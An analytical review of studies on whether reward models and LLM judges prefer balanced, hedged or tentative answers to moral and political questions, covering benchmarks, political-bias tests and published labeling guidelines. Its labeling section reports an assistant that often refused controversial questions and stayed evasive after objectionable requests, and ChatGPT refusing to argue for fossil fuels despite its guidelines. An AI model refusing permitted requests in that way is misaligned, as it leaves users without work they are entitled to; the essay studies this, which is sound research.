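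The test was also smaller than it looks, because the benchmark's 165,888 comparisons come from combining 576 answer pairs with 288 user profiles. Only 48 of those pairs compare a confident and a tentative version of the same stance (two stances on each of 24 questions). A scorer would have to rate the confident version higher in about 65% of these 48 pairs for the result to differ clearly from chance.

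Ghate and colleagues' test included Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, which appears to be the Skywork Qwen 8B model that strongly preferred plain factual answers to hedged ones in Fein and colleagues' test. Ghate and colleagues don't single it out as preferring confidence, and differences between the tests may explain why. Their hedges were spread through a full answer, whereas Fein and colleagues' prefix made up most of a short one. They also compared the tentative version with an emphatic version instead of a plain one. Zhou and colleagues found that phrases expressing certainty lowered a reward model's scores too, so a penalty for "without doubt" could hide part of a penalty for "perhaps".

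Some of the other pairs happen to come closer to comparing a verdict with a balanced answer. Ghate and colleagues note that the second reply was sometimes more neutral than the first rather than opposed to it, as on abortion. They don't report results for these pairs separately, and the scorers' general preference for secular answers would also affect those results.

Scorers' default preferences may also matter less when the scorers have information about the user. In one test, the prompt described the user's values and preferred style, and each answer matched only one of the two. All six scorers chose the answer that matched the style more often than the one that matched the values, by 33 percentage points on average. A judge given a note that the user likes tentative answers might therefore choose a tentative answer even if it takes the side the user rejects.

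### Opposing verdicts on questions that divide people

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree and measured how often language models took a side. The questions came from ten datasets and ranged from political controversies to matters of taste.

Two of the datasets contain moral dilemmas. MoCa Moral has 43 stories, including one about whether a patient should undergo a procedure that will leave him paraplegic but save four others from paraplegia. At most 70% of the people who judged each story gave the same answer. Scruples Anecdotes has 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong.

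Five models answered the questions by taking either side or calling the question debatable. They also judged two arguments per question, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model in up to 100 words each. A pairwise judge could pick a winner or declare a tie, and a pointwise judge scored each argument separately from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the outcome was neutral, meaning a "debatable" answer, a tie or two equal scores.

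| Model | MoCa, answering | MoCa, pairwise judge | MoCa, pointwise judge | Scruples, answering | Scruples, pairwise judge | Scruples, pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 79% | 26% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 73% | 11% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% | 22% | 1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% | 45% | 1% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% | 99% | 27% | 40% |

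On both datasets, every model was much less neutral as a pairwise judge than when answering. In pointwise scoring, Claude gave equal scores more often than it had given neutral answers, as did Llama 70B on the Reddit posts. The other models gave equal scores less often than they had given neutral answers.

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training for nuanced answers may create only "a facade of neutrality". That is a strong conclusion to draw from the pairwise choices, because the prompt told the judge models to choose the better response, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Someone can believe that a dilemma has no right answer and still find one of two arguments better. After reading the judge models' explanations, the researchers themselves concluded that the models gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the stance.

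The order of the arguments may also have reduced the number of ties. Radharapu and colleagues reversed the order in half the cases, but they don't describe comparing each pair in both orders, as they did for a separate debate test. A judge that always chose the first argument would never declare a tie, so it would appear fully committed. This could explain some of the Llama models' very low rates.

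Equal scores from a pointwise judge don't necessarily show neutrality either. Most arguments got high scores, and the two sides' scores differed by only 1.13 points on average, so rounding could easily hide a slight preference.

How often the models gave neutral answers depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4o could call a question debatable, it gave neutral answers to 84% of the MoCa dilemmas and 73% of the Reddit posts. When it got the question without a list of options, the figures were 30% and 21%. Much of its neutrality on moral questions therefore came from being offered a neutral option.

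The researchers also had GPT-4o judge one-word verdicts such as "Yes" and "No". On the MoCa dilemmas, it gave 228 of these a score of 1 and the other 30 a score of 2. Its explanations mostly described the answers as too short to be helpful. In pairwise judging, it rated the two bare verdicts as tied in 96% of the MoCa comparisons and 99% of the Reddit ones. The tie rate was only 7% on a set of ambiguous questions about which of two events explained a story, so GPT-4o could choose between very short answers in other cases. On the moral questions, it apparently had little preference for either verdict until it had arguments to compare.

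These low scores would distort a simple test of hedging. If a researcher compared "Yes, he did wrong" with a paragraph about both sides, the paragraph would probably score higher because it was longer and gave reasons.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* doesn't compare both-sides answers with direct verdicts. Every argument defended one side, and the researchers used another copy of the model as a critic to prevent concessions to the other side, so the arguments had few caveats. A pairwise judge that picks a winner 99% of the time might still prefer a balanced answer to either argument.

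### What experts reward in a moral answer

Developers can also write down what a good moral answer should contain and have an LLM judge check for it. *MoReBench* (2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 scoring criteria. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, so an answer gains points for meeting positive criteria and loses points for meeting negative ones. The criteria show what the experts valued, but the scores don't show what the judge would prefer by default, because it is following instructions.

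In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue toward a summit for the sake of medical research or turn back because a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The list has 18 positive criteria with a total weight of 45. Three of these, worth 8 points together, require the answer to state clearly whether to continue, justify that choice, and confirm that it fits the values discussed. The other 37 points are for recognizing and weighing considerations, such as the risk to the team and the loss of research that could save lives.

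These criteria therefore give much more credit for discussion than for a verdict. A both-sides answer that covered every consideration could earn 37 of the 45 points, while a bare "Turn back" could earn only 3. An answer with the same considerations and a well-supported verdict could earn all 45.

They also discourage one kind of firmness, giving a weight of −3 to any claim that one option is "universally the correct option". A climber can recommend turning back without making such a claim, but an LLM judge might not always distinguish the two. The judge used for the main results scored 76% on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with human graders.

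Under the instructions to the experts, the criteria could allow an answer that explained the trade-offs between several valid options without choosing one when a model was advising a person. The criteria could require a definite answer when all reasonable arguments led to the same conclusion or when the model had to act for itself. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model was advising a person.

The researchers asked experts to write arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas to check that the criteria didn't favor one verdict over another. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. However, the instructions required every strong argument to reach a distinct conclusion, so the test doesn't show how an equally thorough argument without a distinct conclusion would have scored.

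Some evidence suggests that balanced reasoning scored poorly on the criteria for helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32% of these criteria, compared with 71% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers attribute Claude's result to detached analysis and a tendency to recommend a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. In their example, Claude wrote only that it should provide "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks and practical solutions".

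This evidence is limited because the scores are for the reasoning that models produce before they answer, not for the final replies. Gemini 2.5 models also satisfied only 27–35% of the helpfulness criteria, and the paper doesn't attribute their scores to excessive balance.

Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a length-corrected score for each model:

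corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

The MoReBench benchmark corrects scores for length, so a model that averages 60 points with 2,000 characters drops to 30 and falls behind one that averages 45 points with 1,000 characters, which keeps its 45. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) explain in *MoReBench*, their summary of the benchmark, that the correction rewards economical reasoning. It changes the rankings considerably. In the five model families compared by size, the largest model never led before the correction but led in four after it.

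Dividing by length is a crude way to separate style from length. The formula halves the score whenever the length doubles, whether or not the extra text raised the score. A model that averaged 60 points with 500-character answers would get 120, more than a perfect answer of the reference length. Researchers comparing verdicts with both-sides answers could avoid these problems by making the answers equally long.

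### A controlled test of moral verdicts

To test for a preference for hedging, researchers would need both settled and contested moral questions. They could ask people outside the project to judge a large pool of cases. A case might count as settled if at least 95% of them gave the same answer, and as contested if no more than 70% did, the limit Radharapu and colleagues used for the MoCa stories. The two sets should also cover similar subjects. If the contested set asks about euthanasia for a dying patient who requests it, the settled set could ask about a doctor who kills a healthy patient against her will. Otherwise, a difference between the sets could come from the subject rather than the level of agreement.

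All the answers to a question would open with the same considerations. For the factory owner who locked the fire exits, the opening could be: "Locking the exits put the workers' lives at risk. The thefts were costing the owner money. An inspector knew about the locks and did nothing." Each answer would then have a different eleven-word ending.

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | He did wrong, and that is the answer to your question. |
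| Verdict with a plain addition | He did wrong. The inspector shares some of the blame too. |
| Verdict with a caveat | He did wrong, although the inspector shares some of the blame. |
| Tentative verdict | I think he probably did wrong, though I'm not entirely sure. |
| Both-sides answer | Some people would condemn him for this, and others would not. |

The second and third endings make the same claims, so any difference in their scores would show the effect of presenting the inspector's blame as a qualification. Comparing the first ending with the fourth would show the effect of stated doubt, and comparing it with the last would show the effect of giving a verdict. The researchers should write several versions of each ending, because a reward model might react to a particular phrase such as "the answer to your question". Fluent readers should also check the wording.

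To test whether a reward model prefers balanced answers to contested moral or political questions, researchers need to compare the balanced answer with a verdict on each side. Suppose a model gives 3 points to an answer that permits euthanasia, 2 to a both-sides answer and 1 to an answer that condemns it. This model prefers the permissive side of the debate. But a researcher who tested only the condemning verdict would conclude that it prefers balance, and one who tested only the permissive verdict would conclude that it prefers direct verdicts.

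The researchers would score every version with several reward models, then report how often each version won and the score gap divided by the typical spread of that model's scores. They could also have LLM judges compare each pair in both orders, with ties allowed and no rubric that mentions nuance or clarity. With 400 settled and 400 contested questions, each win rate would have a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. More wordings for the same questions would make the results less dependent on particular phrases, but would not replace a larger variety of questions.

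The test also needs a human baseline, because a reward model that often chooses both-sides answers could be reflecting what people want. People who don't know the test's purpose would give their own view on the contested questions, then choose between the same pairs of answers. If they chose the both-sides answer 45% of the time and a reward model chose it 60% of the time, the model would favor it by 15 percentage points more than people do.

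The possible results would have quite different implications for training.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The both-sides answer loses on settled questions and wins on contested ones | The reward model may be favoring accuracy, with no general preference for balance. |
| The both-sides answer wins on both kinds of question, but people prefer the verdict on settled ones | The reward model favors balance even where people want a verdict. |
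| The both-sides answer wins on both kinds of question, and people choose it about as often | The reward model matches people's preference for balance. |
| The both-sides answer loses on both kinds of question | The reward model favors verdicts, so a chatbot's balance would have to come from another part of its training or from its instructions. |
| The caveat beats the plain addition, but the both-sides answer loses to the verdict | Training on these scores would encourage qualified verdicts, not answers without one. |
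| The tentative verdict loses to the direct one, but the both-sides answer wins | The reward model penalizes stated doubt but accepts a confident refusal to take sides. |

The last result would fit the earlier findings on factual and technical questions, where reward models penalized "I'm not entirely sure" but often preferred vague overviews.

Researchers could adapt the contested half of the test from *MoReBench*, in which experts make a strong case for each of two opposing conclusions on 30 dilemmas. Replacing the conclusion of each argument with a neutral sentence of the same length would give 60 pairs, 30 for each side, with the same considerations in both versions. The settled half would need new cases, because the benchmark's dilemmas were chosen or rewritten to be hard to decide.

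## Left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced political answers

If a reward model scores right-leaning verdicts lower than left-leaning ones, a both-sides answer will more easily outscore a right-leaning verdict. A chatbot trained on those scores could become more reserved about right-leaning views than left-leaning ones. Researchers have looked for this kind of political bias in reward models since 2024, but they have mostly compared left-leaning answers with right-leaning ones and left out balanced answers.

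### Paired political statements

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of short statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning statement is that employers should decide.

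Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score than the right-leaning ones. The models were a small DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, a 3-billion-parameter model from the RAFT project, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. The gap, relative to the typical spread of scores, was wider in the larger models, but the three also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

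The lean varied considerably by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates a baseline effect of political lean and how far each topic departs from it. The table shows the sum of the two for seven of the topics, which is the difference in score between right-leaning and left-leaning statements. Positive numbers mean the right-leaning statements scored higher. The last column covers reward models that the researchers trained only on facts.

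| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation was the only listed topic on which the ordinary reward models favored the right. If a chatbot were trained on their scores, its penalty for a right-leaning verdict would therefore depend on the topic. The penalty might be large on climate change and zero on taxes.

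### Reward models trained only on facts

Human preference data mixes many aims, so a reward model's political lean could come from raters' politics, a preference for kindness, or something else. Fulay and colleagues tried to isolate one aim, truthfulness, by training new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), SciQ (school science) and a set of obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In a typical SciQ pair, the true statement is that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation, and the false one is that it protects the earth from pollution.

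The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset at three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each training run on five different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the models gave left-leaning TwinViews statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones. Larger models usually leaned further left.

They then checked two possible explanations. The first was that the factual datasets contained political content. A keyword search followed by hand labeling found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the 11-of-12 result comes from training runs that excluded it.

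The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share some habit of wording, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model on the same data, using only runs of up to three words. It leaned the same way as the neural models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the neural models' scores.

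The second check is weaker than the first, because a large language model can learn a general tone that no three-word phrase captures. Seven of the ten false FEVER statements that the paper prints as samples deny or restrict something, with words like "incapable", "refused" and "only", while none of the ten true ones does. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give lower scores to negative or exclusionary claims in general. Some of the right-leaning TwinViews statements are claims of this kind, such as the statement that only a man and a woman should be able to marry.

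The result of eleven out of twelve is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all twelve combinations used the same test statements and the same family of base models, Pythia. Any peculiarity of either would affect every result.

### What else differs within a pair

TwinViews matches its statements by topic but not by the claims they make. In one sample pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that government subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model may prefer the first because of its politics, its apparent plausibility, or its cheerful tone.

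Tone may affect scores across the dataset. In the paper's samples, most of the nine left-leaning statements describe something a policy would achieve, while several of the right-leaning ones describe harm, such as a basic income discouraging people from working. Reward models trained on polite, positive answers could score the left-leaning statements higher because of their tone alone.

Differences in factual content are probably most serious on topics like climate change. If some right-leaning statements there deny established findings, scoring them lower is accurate and shouldn't count as bias. This objection applies much less to the death penalty or family leave, where the two sides mainly want different things.

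Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix has no such instruction. Two of them read random samples and found that every statement took a political position and was on the intended side. They also had a small Gemma model estimate how likely each statement was to be liberal or conservative. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% chance of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. The right-leaning statements may therefore be somewhat milder, or written more in the other side's style, as in one saying that parents should be free to choose early schooling that fits their values. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style.

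### Whose survey answers reward models match

Survey questions avoid some of these problems because people have answered the same questions with the same options. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down into 60 groups by party, income, religion and so on. In 2024, seven open reward models scored every option for every question.

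To compare scores with people's answers, Elle turned them into percentages. If r is the score of an option, its share is

share = e^r / (sum of e^r over all the options)

The alignment between a reward model and a group is 1 if the two sets of percentages are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also tended to match people who identified with neither major party better than people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 for party and 0.69 for ideology, although each category has only four or five groups.

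This pattern doesn't contradict TwinViews, although "left-leaning" would suggest a different one. A reward model can prefer the left-leaning position in a pair and still prefer a moderate position to both.

The measure may also favor divided groups. If a reward model is indifferent between two options, each gets a 50% share, and the model's alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 but only 0.55 with a group that splits 95 to 5. A reward model with no political preference would therefore seem to represent divided groups better than people at the ideological extremes, who tend to agree more with each other. The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score keeps the options in the same order but makes the reward model's preferences look stronger, which may explain some of the large differences in alignment between models.

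Elle removed the option of refusing to answer, so the survey test can't show how the reward models score a refusal. Another part of the study gives some indication, using questions about which of two people in a story did something, such as planting a bomb, with "unknown" as a third option. One reward model, Beaver, never gave "unknown" the highest score, while two OpenAssistant models built on Pythia tended to score it highest. Half of these questions can't be answered from the story, so "unknown" is sometimes correct, and a model should neither always reject it nor favor it by default. The contrast suggests that reward models differ widely in how they score answers that don't commit to a choice.

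### What a reward model inherits

Fulay and colleagues did not establish where the political lean comes from. It may come from the language model that developers train into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 study of one-word answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. They used 54 prompts and sorted the words by the values they express, using dictionaries compiled by psychologists.

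Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The effect size was medium by the usual convention, and the difference reversed, as expected, when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

The same difference was present in the base models before anyone had trained them on preferences. The researchers ranked the words by how likely each pretrained model was to produce them, and Llama again put achievement words higher than Gemma did, while Gemma put relationship words higher. The versions that developers had gone on to train to follow instructions differed in the same way. For these later versions, the researchers also scored each word by how much more likely Llama was than Gemma to produce it:

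score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of an instruction-trained Llama model with an instruction-trained Gemma model.

Training on preferences reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. When the researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork project, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to close the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both.

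None of these results measure political lean. On a second dictionary, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate fairness and care with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity with conservatives, so neither family is clearly further left.

Still, the models trained on facts could have inherited their political lean from the original Pythia models. If Pythia already favored left-leaning statements, a short period of training on ozone and Wikipedia would probably not have changed that. The simple three-word model, which had no earlier training, showed no consistent lean except on one dataset. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models tended to lean right before fine-tuning. They could test whether the lean was inherited by checking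 which TwinViews statements the original Pythia models were more likely to produce.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead attributes the left lean to developers' training objectives, which it argues are consistent with left-leaning principles. The experiments with factual data concern only one of those objectives, truthfulness, and the lean they found was small on most topics.

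### Where judges place a balanced answer

The closest thing to a three-way comparison comes from LLM judges. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) place chatbots' answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan wrote one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The judges' average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5.

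These numbers show where the judges placed each answer on a left-right scale, not how good they thought it was. A score of −62 doesn't mean that the judges thought the right-leaning answer was worse, although Khetan and Khetan write that the judges "strongly penalize right responses". The judges placed the balanced answer left of center, about 35 points from the left-leaning answer and 78 from the right-leaning one.

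Much of that may come from the scoring rules. The judges grade ten traits from 0 to 20, and the program subtracts 10 from each grade and multiplies the result by a weight. Most of the traits concern political values, such as respect for tradition, but two are about manner. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts toward the left with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" counts toward the right with a weight of 1.

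Suppose a balanced answer gets 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. Nuance adds 8 × 0.875 = 7 points and the lack of certainty adds 6. The answer therefore scores 13 points to the left without favoring any left-wing policy, close to the judges' +15.5. The same scoring moves any firm verdict to the right, including a left-wing one.

The effect also appears in the benchmark's chatbot results. Claude's average was about 45 points to the left of Grok's. The two traits of manner account for about 14 of those points, so part of the apparent political difference is a difference in how firmly the two chatbots commit to a position.

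### Unequal verdicts and the pull toward balance

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores a left-leaning verdict 1.0, a right-leaning verdict 0.2 and a balanced answer to the same question 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the balanced answer would win about 55% of comparisons with the left-leaning verdict and 73% of those with the right-leaning one. Switching to balanced answers would raise a chatbot's reward by only 0.2 if it started with left-leaning verdicts, but by 1.0 if it started with right-leaning ones.

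Averaging the two verdicts hides the difference between them. A researcher who used the mean, 0.6, would report that balanced answers win about 65% of the time and might conclude that the reward model prefers them in general.

The inequality doesn't depend on the balanced answer's score. In the table, the verdicts stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and only the balanced answer's score changes.

| Score of the balanced answer | Wins against the left-leaning verdict | Wins against the right-leaning verdict |
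|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.0 | 27% | 45% |

In every row, the balanced answer's lead over the right-leaning verdict is 0.8 points greater than its lead over the left-leaning one. If L, R and B are the three scores, then

(B − R) − (B − L) = L − R

and B drops out. A test that compares only left with right, like TwinViews, therefore measures how unequal the pull toward balance is, provided that its statements score like full answers. It can't show which row of the table applies. In the first row, the reward model favors balance over both verdicts. In the second, it draws a chatbot away from right-leaning verdicts and toward left-leaning ones, with balance in between. In the third, it favors verdicts from either side.

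No published study appears to have used reward models to score left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions. Such a study would be fairly easy to do. TwinViews could supply pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning verdicts, and a writer could add a both-sides statement of the same length to each pair, in two versions that mention the positions in opposite orders. Pairs in which one side praises a policy and the other attacks it would need rewriting first.

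Some tests of chatbots also leave out balanced answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that political questionnaires with fixed options don't allow a balanced answer, so a reported left lean may come from the format. The chatbot in that study gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 open prompts. The scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative), includes balance but doesn't isolate it, because answers that favor neither side and answers whose lean is unclear both score zero. A balanced format also doesn't guarantee equal approval, since liberals approved of most chatbots' default answers more than conservatives did in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026).

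Tests of finished chatbots don't show what a reward model contributed to their political answers, since developers can also produce balance with written instructions or with a reward designed for the purpose. In a *Washington Post* test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually presented both sides within it.

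*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses an LLM judge to compare each answer with one left-wing and one right-wing example and place it on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward is highest at the midpoint. The judge also gives up to two points for helpfulness, which depends on whether the answer reaches a genuine conclusion. An answer that leans toward neither example therefore loses points if it avoids a conclusion.

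## What labeling guidelines told raters to prefer

A reward model that favors balanced or tentative answers may have learned this from raters who were following instructions. Developers have published parts of their labeling instructions since 2022. They asked raters to reward answers that were honest about uncertainty, avoided harm and, in one case, stayed neutral on controversial topics. A rater who applied these rules as written would seldom have had a reason to prefer a hedged answer when a moral question was settled.

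### The InstructGPT labelers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, with RLHF to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The paper prints an excerpt from the labeling instructions, which told the contractors to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. To be helpful, an output had to answer the question the user meant to ask and not ramble. The excerpt has no rule about balance or controversial topics.

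On settled facts, the instructions favored directness. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear".

When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT still hedged. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed several unpredictable factors, and then offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused such answers by instructing labelers to "reward epistemic humility". Labelers may then have favored outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

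This account of how a labeling instruction could lead to hedging comes from the developer, but it is only a suspicion. The researchers did not count how often InstructGPT hedged, and they picked the pumpkin example to illustrate the problem. They also did not train a second reward model on labels collected without the instruction. The hedging could also have come from the contractors' sample answers, which the model learned to imitate before it was trained with the reward model.

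Another of the paper's examples suggests that a model can also produce something like a both-sides answer because it fails to detect that a question is absurd. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT responded that there was no clear answer, described several theories and left the matter to each individual. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

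The printed excerpt also only partly reflects the instructions used in training the reward model. It comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, when labelers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, whereas during training they prioritized helpfulness. The excerpt also omits the instruction about epistemic humility.

Labelers may already have been inclined toward caution. OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, including judgmental and political material. It also tested how they answered sensitive prompts that called for nuance. During labeling, the contractors recorded whether each output expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. The reward model learned from their rankings, not from these records, and the printed instructions don't tell labelers to rank opinionated outputs lower. For borderline cases, the instructions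 suggest considering which output the labeler would rather receive from a helpful customer assistant. Many people would not expect moral judgments from a customer assistant, so a labeler could have preferred the more reserved output without being told to.

### Evasive replies to harmful requests

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Anthropic's earlier procedure, which collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers compared two responses and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. For the harmlessness task, they wrote prompts likely to provoke harmful replies.

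An assistant trained on these judgments often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs. The separate tasks make that plausible, since a rater asked only to choose the less harmful reply has no reason to mark down a refusal.

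The remark is evidence about what raters rewarded when users made harmful requests. Bai and colleagues don't report how often the evasive reply won, or how the reward model scored evasive and direct replies to the same prompt. They also don't discuss how raters treated balanced answers to ordinary moral questions.

Anthropic changed the instruction for its next round of evaluations, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues say that without this change, the harmlessness scores of a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness would have differed more.

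In training the new assistant, the company also replaced human labels for harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared responses according to about ten written principles. The aim was an assistant that still refused unethical requests but explained its objections, which is not the same as asking for balance. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The revised response gives a direct verdict, calling this an invasion of privacy and strongly advising against it.

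### Neutrality on "culture war" topics

OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT's reviewers to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", according to the company's post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). OpenAI released a portion of the guidelines with the post. They dated from July 2022, and OpenAI had updated them that December, Kopytoff reported in *Fortune* (*‘I can’t answer that’*, 2023). Their section on "culture war" topics listed abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle".

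The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces labeling guidelines under which the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and break politically loaded questions into simpler factual ones where possible. It should not side with a political party or judge a group as good or bad.

These rules did not require balance in every answer on a controversial topic. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot was supposed to write one "without qualifiers". A reviewer who followed this instruction would have marked down a response with caveats or opposing arguments.

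The guidelines made an exception for ideas, actions and crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. The chatbot should not argue for these in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements. This would stop a chatbot from defending slavery, but it doesn't tell reviewers to prefer an answer that condemns slavery to one that only describes it.

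The exception also leaves out lesser wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, such as locking a factory's fire exits. Most reviewers would probably not consider that a culture-war topic, but the description "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle" is loose enough that a cautious reviewer could apply it to many moral questions.

ChatGPT did not consistently behave as the guidelines required. The Verge mentions complaints that the chatbot had refused to argue for using more fossil fuels, a request it should have granted under the guidelines. It had also given an absolute verdict on a dilemma instead of hedging, stating that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. Critics chose these examples to show bias, so we can't infer from them how common either behavior was. The fossil-fuel instruction may also have been added later, since OpenAI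 revised the guidelines after ChatGPT's launch.

### Balance, warnings and honest doubt

The instructions to take no side, prevent harm and be honest about uncertainty can all lead a rater to choose the more reserved answer. But they have different purposes and give different results on particular questions.

| Instruction | Whether euthanasia is permissible | Whether the factory owner did wrong by locking the fire exits |
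|---|---|---|
| Take no side on contested topics | Describe the main positions without choosing one | Does not apply |
| Avoid or discourage harm | Respond with care if the user may be in danger | Make clear that locking the exits put lives at risk |
| State uncertainty honestly | Say which relevant facts are in doubt | Give a firm verdict, because the facts are clear |

None of the instructions favors a hedged answer about the fire exits. The instruction about harm may favor a direct verdict. InstructGPT's labelers recorded whether an output encouraged or failed to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, so a neutral discussion of abuse could have counted against the model.

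The rules on neutrality and uncertainty can also conflict. A chatbot that says "I think euthanasia is probably permissible" expresses doubt but takes a side, so a rater could prefer its answer because of the rule on uncertainty. Another rater could follow the rule on neutrality and prefer a confident summary of both positions, even though it expresses no doubt.

### From labeling guidelines to the Model Spec

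OpenAI later published a longer document, the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), describing how its models should behave. It planned to use the draft as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation from earlier RLHF work. The draft therefore gives some indication of what labelers had already been following, but doesn't show which parts they had seen.

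OpenAI's draft Model Spec treated neutrality and uncertainty as separate matters, so a labeler would have been wrong to read them as one general instruction to be cautious. Its default behaviors, as listed in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, include "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's goals. That goal gives the company a reason to want reserved answers on divisive subjects, even if raters and users would prefer a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that its goals can conflict and uses a ranking of instructions, called the chain of command, to settle such conflicts.

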